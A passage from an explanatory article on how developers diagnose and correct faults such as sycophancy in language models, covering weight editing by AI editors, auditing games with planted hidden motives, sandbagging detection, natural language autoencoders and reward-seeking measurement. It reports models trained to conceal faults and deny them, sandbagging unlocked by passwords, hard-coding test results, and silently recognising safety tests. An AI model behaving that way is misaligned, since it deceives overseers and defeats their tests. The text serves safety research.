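where s sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a weight of 0.50 rises to 0.58 in the flattering copy and to 0.53 in the candid one. The difference is 0.05, so with s = 1 the corrected weight is 0.45. Both fine-tunings also teach the model things that have nothing to do with flattery, such as how long a reply should be, and the subtraction removes much of what they share.

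Fierro and Roger found that the method reduced sycophancy on kinds of prompts the fine-tuning data did not cover. It often changed behaviour more than activation steering did before the model's general abilities declined. It could also undo part of the sycophancy a model had acquired while learning an unrelated task, without losing the model's gains on that task.

This is better evidence on sycophancy than ROME provides, but it gives little support for inspecting parameters. Two rounds of ordinary training produced the direction θ₊ − θ₋, which has one number for each of the model's parameters, and nobody has explained any of these numbers. If the flattering examples were also warmer than the candid ones, the direction would include warmth, and a developer would discover this only by testing the corrected model.

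### A language model as the editor

MIT researchers Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, diagnose and edit other neural networks. It reads, repairs and writes their weights without gradients, the calculations that training uses to adjust parameters. The researchers call this weight-space programming. They describe it in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a post that Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* dates to 2 November 2026.

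In one repair, Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often repeated the same passages while reasoning about a maths problem until it reached its token limit. Before the repair, 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) ("Like gene editing for neural networks"). Astra had access to the weights through Python and studied the model's answers to practice problems. It linked the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and adjusted the weights there, changing 131,072 of roughly 800 million parameters, or 0.016%. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

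Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K (school-level word problems), and from 21% to 62.3% on IFEval (instruction following).

Astra improved the model's accuracy by removing an obstacle that had stopped it from using mathematical abilities it already had. Before the edit, about 7% of its MATH-500 answers ended before the limit, and a similar share were correct. After the edit, about 67% ended in time, a rise of 60 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 40 points to 48%.

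Takehi and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model that hardly ever looped, but found no significant gain. Its errors were ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, which no single local change would fix.

The formula W′ = W − αuuᵀW weakens a direction u in a weight matrix, where u has length 1 and α is the fraction to remove. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) supplied it as a tool in a later experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. If u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, an output of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4). The edit halves the output along u for every input, so it is safe only if the model uses that direction for little else. IFEval scores improved after Astra's edit, which suggests that it did no great damage of this kind, although the unedited model rarely finished its answers, so its scores had little room to fall.

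The size of the gain also depends on the sampling settings, which control how a model chooses each next token from the probable ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Changing these settings can make loops more or less common without any change to the parameters.

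Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra two language models, one of them sycophantic, and asked which was which. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), which summarises the post, reports that Astra could not tell from the weights alone. It succeeded once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which exist only while a model processes a particular input. So the useful evidence for sycophancy, the fault closest to the umbrella shop, came from running the model.

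### What the editors read in the weights

Matthew Honnibal, another critic cited by Goworek and colleagues, points out that only three of the original experiments used raw weights alone. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could also use Python, and in the Qwen repair it could run the model. An editor with those tools can guess, test and try again, so a successful edit does not prove that it understood the weights at the start.

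Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated some of the other experiments in three days, but not the Qwen repair. They showed Astra the weights of four small networks trained to play games such as Breakout and Pac-Man, and it correctly named the game in every run. When they shuffled the weights, it did no better than chance, so it must have used information in how the weights were arranged.

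Astra mostly read the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object, such as an obstacle, in one square of a 10 × 10 board. The weights for squares where an object never appears stay close to their small initial values, so a person can see where the paddle or the maze is in a simple heatmap of that layer. To test whether Astra could go further, the researchers trained networks on three games that the original experiment had not used. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "no-op" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly concluded that the player collected moles by stepping on them. It had recovered the layout but not how the game worked, which is the kind of information that would usually matter more in an audit.

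The same team tested whether Astra could recognise a tampered language model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code. They trained small models with 190 million parameters, and made some of them produce gibberish after a secret keyword. When the poisoned examples were present throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model out of a pair in all 10 runs. When the researchers instead added the fault by fine-tuning a clean model, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. The fine-tuned model differed from the clean one by small changes spread over all its weights. This harder case is more relevant to flattery, because most of the stages that might teach a chatbot to flatter are some kind of fine-tuning.

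Astra did not find the keyword or describe the gibberish correctly in any run. In the model poisoned during training, it found rare tokens with unusual weights, which were a real difference between the models, but it mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish.

Ahmed found that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, also mixed accurate measurements with wrong explanations. He gave it no tools, only the full weights of small image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. For two classifiers, it correctly identified the training data as CIFAR-10, a famous collection of photographs in ten categories. It also identified that the last layer's weights divided the ten outputs into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals.

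Ahmed then moved the vehicle categories to different output positions, without changing what the network computed. Claude found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the categories in each group as if they were still in CIFAR-10's usual order, and it was wrong about every pair it interpreted. It also mistook networks trained on fast-food pictures for CIFAR-10 networks. For a network trained on satellite images, it used the label "frog" for an output favoured by a feature that responded most strongly to trees.

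Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with its memory of well-known datasets, and he found no sign that it traced the computation through the middle of the network. His tests were mostly single runs on one model, and he did not test Astra or any edits. Still, the results suggest that when one language model is asked to diagnose another, it is useful to change the labels or the order of the parts and check whether the explanation changes with them.

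The networks that can be read from end to end are ones that Astra wrote itself. In the Turing team's replication, Astra's network for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, against 517 in the original post. Two models then independently translated one of its Breakout networks into Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network worked like a program because Astra had designed it as one, setting most weights to zero and using large values to switch units fully on or off. Nobody has a short list of rules for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks for that task were right only about 50% of the time. Ordinary training of the same architecture reached 97%.

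Goworek and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's verdict that Astra is "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". This differs from the claim in the post's subtitle that language models can "natively" read and write weights. The ability Nanda describes would still be valuable, since one of the main objections to inspecting large models was that such research takes a long time.

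### Comparisons with training

An edit may improve on the unedited model and still be worse than a short round of fine-tuning. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and limited how often the models could run the networks. A repair's score depends on how much of the possible improvement it achieves, with deductions for damage elsewhere. For example, a 10% drop in accuracy on a separate test lowers the score by 20%.

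On the 13 repair tasks, which include endless reasoning loops and sycophancy, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 out of 1. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571, but only over nine tasks, because it did not attempt the four loop tasks. Opus scored above zero on three of those four and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models that tried them scored zero. Marasini and colleagues conclude that when the model being repaired was a language model, no agent came close to matching a fix fitted with gradients.

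For half of the 42 tasks, the reference solution had access to something the agents lacked, such as gradients or practice prompts. The scores are also lower bounds, because suspected rule-breaking counts as zero until a person has reviewed it. Even so, the agents did badly when they could barely run the model, which is the position of someone who has to correct it by inspection alone.

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared editing with training more evenly. Four frontier models edited Qwen2.5-0.5B to perform six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, translating words into French and adding seven. Each editor had 16 examples and could run the model 50 times, but could not compute gradients. The training methods had the same 16 examples and included LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns small,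 low-rank changes to chosen matrices. The accuracies below are averages over the six tasks.

| Method | Parameters changed (median) | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8,512 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,358,075 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (150 turns) | 374,080 | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 545,664 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | 22,020,064 | 87.9% | 87.9% |
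| Fine-tuning all parameters | 494,018,107 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The unedited model scored close to zero without examples in its prompt, so the edits worked. No difference between finished edits and training was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The editors had the advantage of already knowing French and arithmetic. They also wrote extra examples, which in some runs covered up to 98% of the hidden test questions. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 supplied examples, Astra's average fell to 81.0%, while the training methods scored between 86.5% and 88.2%.

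The edits' clearest weakness was generalisation. The test prompts all had the form "Input: … Output:", which the editors knew. When the researchers reworded the prompts as questions and answers, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a rank-one change found by training and 89% for the unedited model with examples in its prompt. When Astra was told in advance that four wordings would count, its edits worked much better on those four. But both its edits and fine-tuning generalised little beyond the wordings they were given. On five further wordings, Astra's edits averaged 20.9%, about the same as the fine-tuned models, which scored between 17.1% and 29.8%.

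The weights show why. In many runs the editors had built a small unit like the lookup table in ROME, with a key that decides when it fires and a value that it adds to the model's running store. The key responded more to the prompt's format than to the task. In the runs where this unit caused the change in behaviour, its typical activation was 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0.00 on ordinary text. An edit against flattery that worked this way might stop the model from praising the umbrella shop in the developer's test format but leave its flattery in real conversations unchanged.

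However, someone could notice this defect before releasing the model, because the unit is readable. Fine-tuning shifts 494 million numbers slightly, and those changes cannot be read in this way. Skianis and Likas summarise the benefit as "legibility, not accuracy". To test whether the readable part of each edit caused its effect, they also applied that part alone. In 37 of 47 edits, it kept at least 90% of the accuracy. In five of the others, a recognisable unit was present but different changes produced the effect, so even an edit that looks self-explanatory needs this test.

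Small edits were usually harmless, but not always. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 parameters raised perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by more than 5%, while five of the 14 edits that changed more than 10 million did. But Gemini's edits reduced accuracy on the other five tasks by 13 points on average, and two of the edits responsible changed only 4,478 parameters.

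### Faults that a small edit can reach

The editor does not have to be stronger than the model it repairs. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The best edit it submitted raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and, as with Astra's repair, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made themselves worse, and the 9-billion-parameter version reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

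Fan and colleagues also deliberately damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as the usual entries. The copy could then solve almost nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and replaced the values. On image tasks not used in the repair, the copy recovered to 83% of the original's accuracy.

This is an impressive result for a language model working alone, but the fault was extremely easy to find. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) argues that a fixed procedure can handle such cases. The procedure first looks for matrices with abnormally large entries, which doesn't require running the network. It chose the right type of edit for a given fault 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-parameter language model with the same tools. The comparison covers the structured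 faults that the procedure was designed for, so it doesn't show how well either would handle less structured ones.

Yao also proves two limits that apply whoever does the editing. One follows from the equation y = Wx, in which the same x always gives the same y, whatever the values in W. If the activations entering a layer are identical for a promising business plan and a hopeless one, no change to that layer's weights can make the model praise the first and warn about the second. The distinction has to come from an earlier layer or from new training.

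The other limit applies to removing a direction, as in the formula with u and α. Yao's bound on the harm to normal behaviour grows with how much normal activations vary along that direction. If the model hardly uses the direction except when it loops, removing it does little harm. Removing a direction for sycophancy would probably do more, because honest advice needs encouragement too, and a developer would have to measure how much of that encouragement disappeared along with the empty praise.

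Larger models are also harder to edit. When Skianis and Likas tried models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and harder tasks, most edits still worked but were often much larger. One attempt on the 14-billion-parameter model reached 99% on its task but ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text, raising perplexity from 4.8 to more than 10,000. Commercial models are larger still, and nobody has published a comparable repair of one.

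The successful repairs of language models also began with faults already visible in the models' answers. Astra could read Qwen's repetitive reasoning, and Fan and colleagues opened each session with a report of how the model was failing. Goworek and colleagues removed this help in another of their tests. They gave Astra a base model and two sets of fine-tuned changes to it, one harmless and one with a hidden fault that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help when triggered by a keyword. Astra had only the weights as text and could not run anything. It chose the faulty set in 13 of 32 runs, and in 17 of 32 when it reasoned for longer, which is no better than guessing. It did not identify the keyword or its effect in any of the 64 runs.

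## Experiments that search a model for a known fault

Goworek and colleagues knew that Astra had missed the keyword because they had chosen it. A developer whose chatbot praises the umbrella shop has no known answer to check against, and can easily mistake a wrong explanation for the right one. To score methods of diagnosis, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and count how often people or AI agents who haven't been told the fault find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

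### A planted motive

In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the company planted the motive in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's training text included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning). Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

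The planted motive was therefore a kind of sycophancy towards the scorer instead of the user. Auditors who noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes had found only a symptom, and still had to work out what connected it to dozens of other odd behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive. Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), that investigates models by chatting with them, analysing data and using interpretability tools.

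Later tests had AI agents look for the same planted motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

Ordinary search can do that too. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later data and spent most of their searches there. However, a real fault may have no document describing it, since the chatbot could develop a preference for umbrella shops without anyone having written about it.

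### Ranking the tools

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger set of planted faults. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown it.

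Many of the models admitted the fault, so the researchers trained them not to. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, the stricter of two versions of this training reduced the share of test prompts on which the models trained on documents admitted the fault from about half to about 2%.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the share of successful audits across all 56 models. The figure for the other four internal tools is an average calculated from the results for each type of model.

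| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Successful audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Four internal tools (average) | Yes | 38–39% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
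| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all make the suspect model write something other than a normal reply. Text completion gives it plain text to continue, without the chat format. The auditor did not use this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The helper model writes many varied prompts, which the auditor rarely did itself.

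In one hidden behaviour, which closely resembles the umbrella problem, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write users' messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, which strongly suggested posing as an employee. With this tool and a helper model, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

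Internal tools did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the auditor exposed this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because it could tell from features about regulation and governance which subject to ask about. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. It succeeded in 15 with each of two external tools.

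These rates depend on the auditor as well as the tools. In a model that cheats at programming by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditor saw this feature but kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have made the connection, and much more capable models now exist. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

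The results also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

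### False alarms and unnecessary probes

Every model in AuditBench has a fault, and the scoring does not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Outside such a benchmark, an auditor also has to recognise when a model has no fault. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could do this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by doing badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills.

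One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three of the others. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

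The probes were the most promising of these methods. They correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many of the tests. But they also reacted to the distracting habits, and the team struggled to tell which signals to trust.

In a second round, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from a given test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. Training on other tests, where the models were not sandbagging, did not work. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. A developer who only wants to recover the hidden ability could train all five models this way without identifying the sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-controlled fault may be easier to train away than sandbagging that a model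 develops by itself.

Probes add little if the answer itself shows the fault. In a small experiment from July 2026, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to cheat at arithmetic. The program that graded it also accepted one specific wrong number for each problem, and the prompt mentioned that number as a hint. A probe scored a random cheating answer higher than a random honest one 99.8% of the time, but simply comparing the answer with the hint was right every time. The probe did little better than chance before the model had written anything, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

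The researchers then changed the grader to require written steps as well, hoping the model would disguise its cheating as honest work. Instead, the model learned to do the arithmetic. A larger model on a harder task might well have learned to disguise its cheating. Many faults also have no equivalent of the hint. For example, no program can compute how good an umbrella shop would be and compare the result with the chatbot's opinion.

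### Turning activations into text

The main evidence for internal tools comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. An NLA describes activations in a few short passages of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone has to interpret.

It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives h, the list of activations at one token in one layer, and writes an explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average value of

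|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that allow a better reconstruction. If the activations record that the user is excited about her umbrella shop, an explanation that mentions her excitement should score higher than one that leaves it out.

The formula does not require z to be true, or even to be in English, so two models trained together could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text. After training, they tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

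Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one reply, the model declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion, but an NLA explanation of its activations read: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

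According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations contained signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

These percentages depend partly on the counting method. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation of any one of them mentioned a test, so a larger sample would probably have given higher figures. They also counted explanations that merely recognised the format of SWE-bench, which is a weaker finding than suspicion of a trap. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its own words. Fraser-Taliente and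 colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one condition with another. Such comparisons appear fairly reliable, because when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in each test.

A more serious problem is that a substantial share of the statements in the explanations are false, and this share did not fall during training. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Statements are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur over several tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's internal reasoning could be wrong just as often, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods before relying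 on them.

Researchers tested an NLA directly on the planted motive from 2025. Without access to the training data, agents identified the motive in 12–15% of audits with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. The researchers had trained the NLA on general text without the fake Oxford documents, yet some of its explanations named the Oxford study. This is better evidence that a motive can be read from activations than the earlier autoencoder results, which depended on those documents.

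The researchers also had an advantage that someone investigating an unknown fault would lack, because they chose a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about individual habits but never about the motive. Even with the right layer, at least 85% of the audits failed.

An NLA also takes too much compute to monitor a whole training run. It generates about 500 tokens to explain the activations at a single token, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Developers can use it on selected passages instead.

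### Diagnosing a motive by training two copies

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA explanations of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own, odd numbers became much more common. The result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

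*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated the same motive without reading activations or parameters. The paper came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Changing that belief should therefore change a reward-seeking model's behaviour.

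They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. To apply the method to flattery, a developer could teach the first copy that graders reward praise while the company's leadership wants candour. The second copy would learn the reverse. Both copies then answer the same questions, and the measure is

grader gap = (rate of praise in the first copy) − (rate of praise in the second copy)

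If the first copy praised hopeless businesses in 80% of replies and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its leadership would have a negative gap, and one that flattered everybody would have a gap of about zero. The documents need to set the two authorities against each other because, if they mentioned only graders who liked praise, the model might infer that users like it too and praise them for that reason.

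The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as two ways of writing the same loop. They applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become more responsive to all invented documents.

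They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish the work without it. The learned belief had only a small effect on the early checkpoint's honesty, but a large effect on the late checkpoint's. A developer who saw only good behaviour on an honesty test could not tell whether the model was honest or had guessed that honesty was being graded.

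Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with planted faults. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit flaws in its grading. The trained model's grader gap on one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of the same model to be sycophantic, one towards users, one towards graders and one towards OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified which group each copy had been trained to flatter.

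An unmodified model showed a gap of 33 points, so the measure has no natural threshold above which a model counts as a reward-seeker. The method also only tests for a motive that somebody has already thought of, such as caring about the grader, whereas an NLA's output might include a motive that nobody had considered.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults are useful evidence about natural ones only if the same tools work on both. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, so planted faults may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually. But they may also be harder to find in one respect, because the AuditBench models were specifically trained to deny their behaviour, unlike an ordinary chatbot that flatters users.

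The training that plants a fault can also damage the model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training had used one-word answers, yes or no, and one model gave no reasons at all when asked to explain a decision. An auditor will learn nothing by questioning such a model, but this is a side effect of the training rather than a sign of secrecy. The researchers retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which restored much of their general ability. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations in the middle of a model into the words they would predict, improved the most at recovering the rule where retraining had restored the most ability.

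The same team planted three biases in medical models and audited 163 of the models. One bias was to choose lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools helped auditors find this bias, but steering towards honesty made it harder to find a bias about age. Auditors who could only question the models succeeded mostly when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues found no simple rule for correcting such results. For the racial bias, the internal tool tested revealed more in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge. For a bias about gender, it revealed less in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so other differences between the models may explain them.

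One suggestion for making planted faults more realistic is to average the faulty model's weights with those of the original. In one model, moving the weights a fifth of the way back towards the original left the planted bias about as strong as before and repaired some of the damage. Moving them two fifths of the way or more made the bias too weak to study.

Researchers don't know the cause of a natural fault in advance, but they can sometimes check a diagnosis by testing a prediction that follows from it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analysed five such conversations and found that the NLA explanations referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, references to Russian appeared even before the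 user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

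## How a training objective changes behaviour

Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's stray Russian answers to faulty training examples without finding the parameters those examples had changed. Training on corrected examples would not require finding those parameters either, because the algorithm determines how to adjust every parameter. It calculates the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the training objective would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed the same.

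The small layer from the earlier example has weights 0.5 and −2 and incoming activations 4 and 1. Adding 0.01 to the first weight raises the output by 0.04, and adding 0.01 to the second raises it by 0.01, so the gradient of the output is (4, 1). If a higher output makes compliments more likely, an update against compliments lowers both weights, the first by four times as much as the second. In a network with many layers, the algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, combining such effects layer by layer. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the model on the same text, however many parameters it has.

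The gradient only partly replaces a diagnosis, because it measures how each parameter affects the score on the training examples but not the parameter's other effects. If a parameter contributes to both flattery and ordinary politeness, and the examples cover only flattery, training will change it and politeness may suffer. Overlapping causes, however, are less of an obstacle for training than for inspection. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a compliment, training can keep weakening both until compliments become rare.

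### From a reported fault to a changed model

Developers have to turn a complaint about a chatbot into a score before they can use it in training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company did this for conversations about mental health, including ones in which users came to depend on the chatbot emotionally. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, measured how often the bad ones occurred, and asked outside clinicians to review the definitions. It then trained the model further and repeated the measurement.

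On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional dependence, the share of replies that met the guides rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of the guides became about 80% less common in real use. OpenAI produced these figures itself, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found 42% fewer undesired replies. The company changed the product at the same time, for example by reminding users to take breaks, so training may not explain all of the improvement in real use. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time, which limits how accurate any score for such replies can be.

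To correct the praise for the umbrella shop, a developer would collect conversations about both bad and good business plans. Without the good plans, a model that discouraged everybody would get a perfect score. The developer would also keep some kinds of advice out of training, to test whether the correction also applies to them.

How a developer combines several tests into one score also matters. Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents three to five tests for each fault. For each test, they calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. If any test shows no improvement, the overall score is zero. This discourages methods that fix only one form of the fault.

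### Turning preferences into a score

For questions that no program can check, such as whether somebody should open an umbrella shop, developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer, gives each reply y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The procedure assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

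P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 0.2 gives 55%. For each comparison, the reward model's loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the reply that the person chose, y₋ is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. If the flattering reply has a reward of 1.2 and the honest reply 1.0, a person who prefers the flattery adds 0.60 to the loss and a person who prefers the honesty adds 0.80. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of comparisons, which moves the predicted preferences towards the observed ones. Only differences between rewards count, so taking 0.6 away from flattery has the same effect as adding 0.6 to honesty.

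People often disagree about which reply is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two studies in which the people comparing texts agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. The reward model reduces such disagreements to one number. An advantage of 0.2 for flattery could mean that everybody slightly prefers it, or that 55% of people love it and 45% strongly dislike it.

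### Limiting how far the model moves

A model trained only to maximise reward would end up giving the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × D, where D = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

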